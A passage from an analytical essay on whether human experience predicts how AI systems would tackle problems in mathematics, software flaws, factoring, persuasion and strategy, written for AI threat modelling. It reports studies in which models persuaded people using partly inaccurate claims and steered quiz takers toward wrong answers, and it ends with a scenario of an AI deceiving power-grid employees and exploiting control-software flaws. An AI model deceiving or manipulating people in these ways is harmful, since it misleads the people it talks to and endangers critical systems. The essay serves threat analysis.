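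Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried much the same plan with the Coppersmith–Winograd identities and others, and had failed. Claude found that Schönhage's identity had the right structure to make it work. The people and the AI differed more on a smaller step. Claude had its own way of translating one of the problems into the table problem. It worked, but the two authors replaced it with translations that had already been published, which also worked.

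This is decent evidence that an AI's mathematics can be close to human mathematics, but weak evidence that any mind would find the same proof. Claude had learned from human mathematics, including Coppersmith's method. Karingula and Lovett used a large group of AI agents to look for simplifications and kept the central idea, but they started from the earlier paper. Nobody has found a second proof independently.

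The human record is a poor guide to what is impossible, which matters for threat models because many security systems rely on problems that people have failed to solve quickly. Decades of failure to beat n² didn't make it a true limit. A proved limit would apply to any mind, but such proofs are rare. The human record was a much better guide to method, since experts could follow the algorithm and soon simplified it.

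### Software flaws and factoring

A flaw in a program exists whether or not anyone is looking for it, so two searchers who examine the same code could find the same flaw even if they think very differently. Researchers have measured how often this happens, because a government that keeps a flaw secret for its own use is counting on nobody else finding it.

In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation studied more than 200 software flaws that a private group had found and kept secret. They estimated that outsiders discover and disclose about 5.7% of such a stockpile each year. In *Taking Stock*, published the same year, Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris used records of more than 4,300 flaws, mostly in web browsers and Android. They estimated a much higher rate, with somebody else finding 15% to 20% of flaws within a year.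 For Android, the figure was about 14% within 60 days and 20% within 90.

If these rates stayed constant, others would find about 25% of the flaws in five years at the RAND rate, and about 62% at 17.5% a year. The rates probably differ because the kinds of flaws and the people searching for them differed. RAND's flaws came from specialists who wanted flaws that would stay secret, and its count missed anyone who found a flaw but did not disclose it. Herr and colleagues studied flaws in popular programs that many people search, often for rewards.

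Low rates of rediscovery can mean that a program has many flaws. Suppose it contains 1,000 flaws, and two searchers each find 100 of them at random. They will have about ten in common. Both have succeeded at the task, but about 90% of the flaws each found are different. So software can show strong task convergence with very little solution convergence, because it offers so many ways to succeed.

In May 2025 the security researcher Sean Heelan tested how often AI models would find a flaw in the Linux operating system that he had already found. Given a section of the code containing the flaw, OpenAI's o3 reported it in 8 of 100 attempts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reported it in 3, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet never did. When Heelan gave o3 a larger section, it found the flaw only once in 100 attempts, but it also found a similar one that he hadn't known about.

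Those models are old, and current ones would probably do much better, so the percentages matter less than the new flaw. Fixing every flaw that people find wouldn't necessarily protect a program from an AI. Two AIs could find more of the same flaws than two people would, since different models often make similar mistakes and may notice similar things too. If so, defenders could learn a lot about what an attacker's AI would find by running a comparable one first.

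Factoring is a purer case, because the number never changes and there is only one correct answer. Some encryption relies on the difficulty of finding the two primes whose product is a given very large number. PostQuantum.com reported in September 2026 that the public record for the RSA challenge numbers, which had stood at 829 bits since 2020, was broken twice in 16 days. Eric Lu of Cognition reached 862 bits on 3 September with the company's Devin agent, and Stephen Weis of Anthropic reached 896 bits on 19 September with Claude.

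Both times, AI agents adapted existing open-source software to run on GPUs, chips also used to train AI models, and used machines that would otherwise have been idle. The similarity is weak evidence of convergence, because both attempts started from software that people had written and the second came just after the first. Still, a forecaster who had studied that kind of software would have had a good idea of how the AI agents would approach factoring, but might have been badly wrong about when they would succeed. Weis said that 1,024-bit keys are now vulnerable to many organisations with large collections of GPUs, so physical resources still limit who can break them.

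### Persuasion

A persuasive argument has to start from what its audience already believes and cares about. The audience therefore limits which arguments work, somewhat as physics limits which cart designs work. This gives very different minds a reason to use similar arguments on the same audience.

In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had nearly 77,000 people in Britain discuss political issues with one of 19 language models. Talking with a model changed people's minds between 41% and 52% more than reading a short message it had written. Training a model to persuade increased its effect by up to 51%, and changing its instructions increased it by up to 27%. Adapting the arguments to the individual made a difference of less than one percentage point.

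The most persuasive set-up moved people by about 16 points on a 100-point scale, and by 26 points if they had disagreed at the start. Models were most persuasive when they filled the conversation with factual claims, but nearly 30% of the claims in the most persuasive set-up were inaccurate. A month later, 36% to 42% of the original effect remained.

Effects on votes for actual candidates can be smaller. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Hause Lin and colleagues (2025) had about 2,300 Americans talk with an AI before the 2024 presidential election. An AI arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. In similar experiments before elections in Canada and Poland, the AI moved opposing voters by about ten points. The effect may have been smaller in the United States because Americans had firmer opinions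 about Harris and Trump.

These experiments didn't test Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI won't outperform trained people. The study that *AI is not normal technology* cites against them comes closer to testing it. Francesco Salvi and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate either another person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had some personal details about its opponent, such as age and politics, it was the more persuasive debater 64% of the time, excluding ties. Without those details, it did about as well as a person. However, its human opponents were ordinary participants, not professional persuaders.

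Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues (2025) offered their human persuaders money to succeed. About 1,200 people took part in an online quiz that paid quiz takers more for correct answers. A human or Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to steer each quiz taker towards a particular answer, and Claude succeeded 7.6 percentage points more often than the humans. When arguing for wrong answers, Claude lowered quiz takers' accuracy by about 15 points and the human persuaders by about 8.

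Those quiz takers unknowingly acted against their own interests, though only a small amount of money was at stake. The result counts somewhat against the prediction. A fairer test would use experienced salespeople or negotiators, give them the same search tools and time to prepare, and have them ask the other person to give up a lot.

An AI that persuades people by giving them many relevant facts is using an old technique, and a well-briefed campaigner could do the same. But a campaigner can't recall facts on hundreds of subjects in seconds, or talk to a million voters in an evening. For threat models, this suggests that human fraud and propaganda are a reasonable guide to the kinds of argument an AI would use, but not to how many people it could reach at once.

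An AI might also discover new methods by trial and error. Narayanan and Kapoor think this will stay slow where it requires experiments on people and organisations, because such experiments can harm society and societies shouldn't let them expand quickly. The AI Futures Project replies that ChatGPT already has a few hundred million conversations a day, and asks how good a model would have to be at learning to extract something useful from them. This is a good reply for persuasion, where it's often immediately clear from a conversation whether an argument worked, but a weaker one for economic policy, because nobody can rerun a recession many times to compare policies.

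### Strategy

In strategy, the best move depends on what other people do, and they can change their behaviour in response. Some games still have a fixed solution. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, let A be the table of payoffs, and let x and y be the two players' strategies, which can include choosing at random. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that

max_x min_y xᵀAy = min_y max_x xᵀAy = v

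In a finite two-player zero-sum game, there is a value v such that one player can guarantee getting at least v and the other can guarantee giving up no more than v. In rock-paper-scissors, v is zero, and a player guarantees it by choosing among the three moves at random with equal probability. Two very different minds that both solved the game would do equally well and could swap strategies without doing worse.

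Six-player poker doesn't have this guarantee, but Pluribus, a program described by Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm (2019), learned it without human examples by playing against copies of itself. It then beat professionals over 10,000 hands. Like the professionals, it had learned to rarely enter a hand by just matching the minimum bet. Players traditionally consider it a mistake to open a round of betting after only matching a bet in the previous round, but Pluribus did this much more often than the professionals.

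Players trained separately may not converge on the same strategies in games that reward cooperation, because several sets of strategies may each work well among players who share them. Driving on the left, for example, works as well as driving on the right if everyone else does it too. In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021), Anton Bakhtin and colleagues trained an AI without human data to play a version of Diplomacy, a board game in which seven countries form and break alliances, where the players couldn't talk. Its style of play was incompatible with that of AIs that had started from human games. Bakhtin and colleagues took this as the first strong evidence that Diplomacy has more than one stable way to play, and suggested that an AI might never become superhuman at it by practising against copies of itself.

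This is some of the clearest evidence against solution convergence, since the rules were identical and the main difference was whether the players had learned from people. It also suggests a limit on how strange a successful strategist can be. An AI that has to deal with people would need to learn human conventions, not just those of its own copies, unless AIs came to make up most of the other players.

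### Fixed and reactive targets

Mathematics and strategy are both non-physical, but the 3SUM problem stayed the same while Claude worked on it, whereas a Diplomacy player's opponents respond to every move. This difference seems more important than anything mathematics and strategy share. Physical problems also differ in this way, so the distinction is independent of the one in premise 5.

| | Fixed target | Reactive target |
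| --- | --- | --- |
| Physical | Smelting aluminium, moving a stone | Treating bacteria that evolve resistance, fighting an army |
| Non-physical | Proving a theorem, factoring a number | Persuading voters, breaking into a network that people defend |

Bacteria can react to a drug even though they have no minds. Doctors began using the antibiotic methicillin around 1960, and British researchers reported resistant bacteria within about two years. A drug that killed bacteria in 1960 might fail a few years later, even though its chemistry hadn't changed. Aluminium oxide, by contrast, has not become resistant to the smelting process that Hall and Héroult discovered in 1886.

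Targets can also change between fixed and reactive. A software flaw stays the same until someone repairs it, and a defender who notices an attack may do so within hours. Voters may be easier to persuade the first time they meet a new technique than the hundredth. Some reactive problems also have a fixed best answer, as von Neumann's theorem shows, so the distinction is a matter of degree.

To judge whether human experience will be a good guide, it is still more useful to ask whether the target is fixed than whether it is physical. Solutions for a fixed target keep working, so people and AIs can build on each other's results for decades. Whether they find the same solution then depends mostly on how many there are. Aluminium smelting has very few, while someone looking for a flaw in a large program may have thousands to find. Tests also stay informative, because a number that an AI fails to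 factor today will be exactly as hard to factor next year, and only the AI and its computers will have changed.

When a target can react, solutions become less effective over time, and what works depends on what the target expects. Human history is useful because people are still the ones reacting, but defences that rely on recognising known human tactics would be least reliable against a mind that had learned different ones. Tests also go out of date as the AI improves and people get used to it.

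Many feared threats combine physical and non-physical elements. Someone defending a power grid against an AI has to consider flaws in the control software, employees whom the AI might deceive, and transformers that take months to replace. Human experience is a good guide to how long replacing the transformers would take. It is much less useful for predicting which flaws the AI would find, and the AI may deceive employees in a way that no one has tried before.
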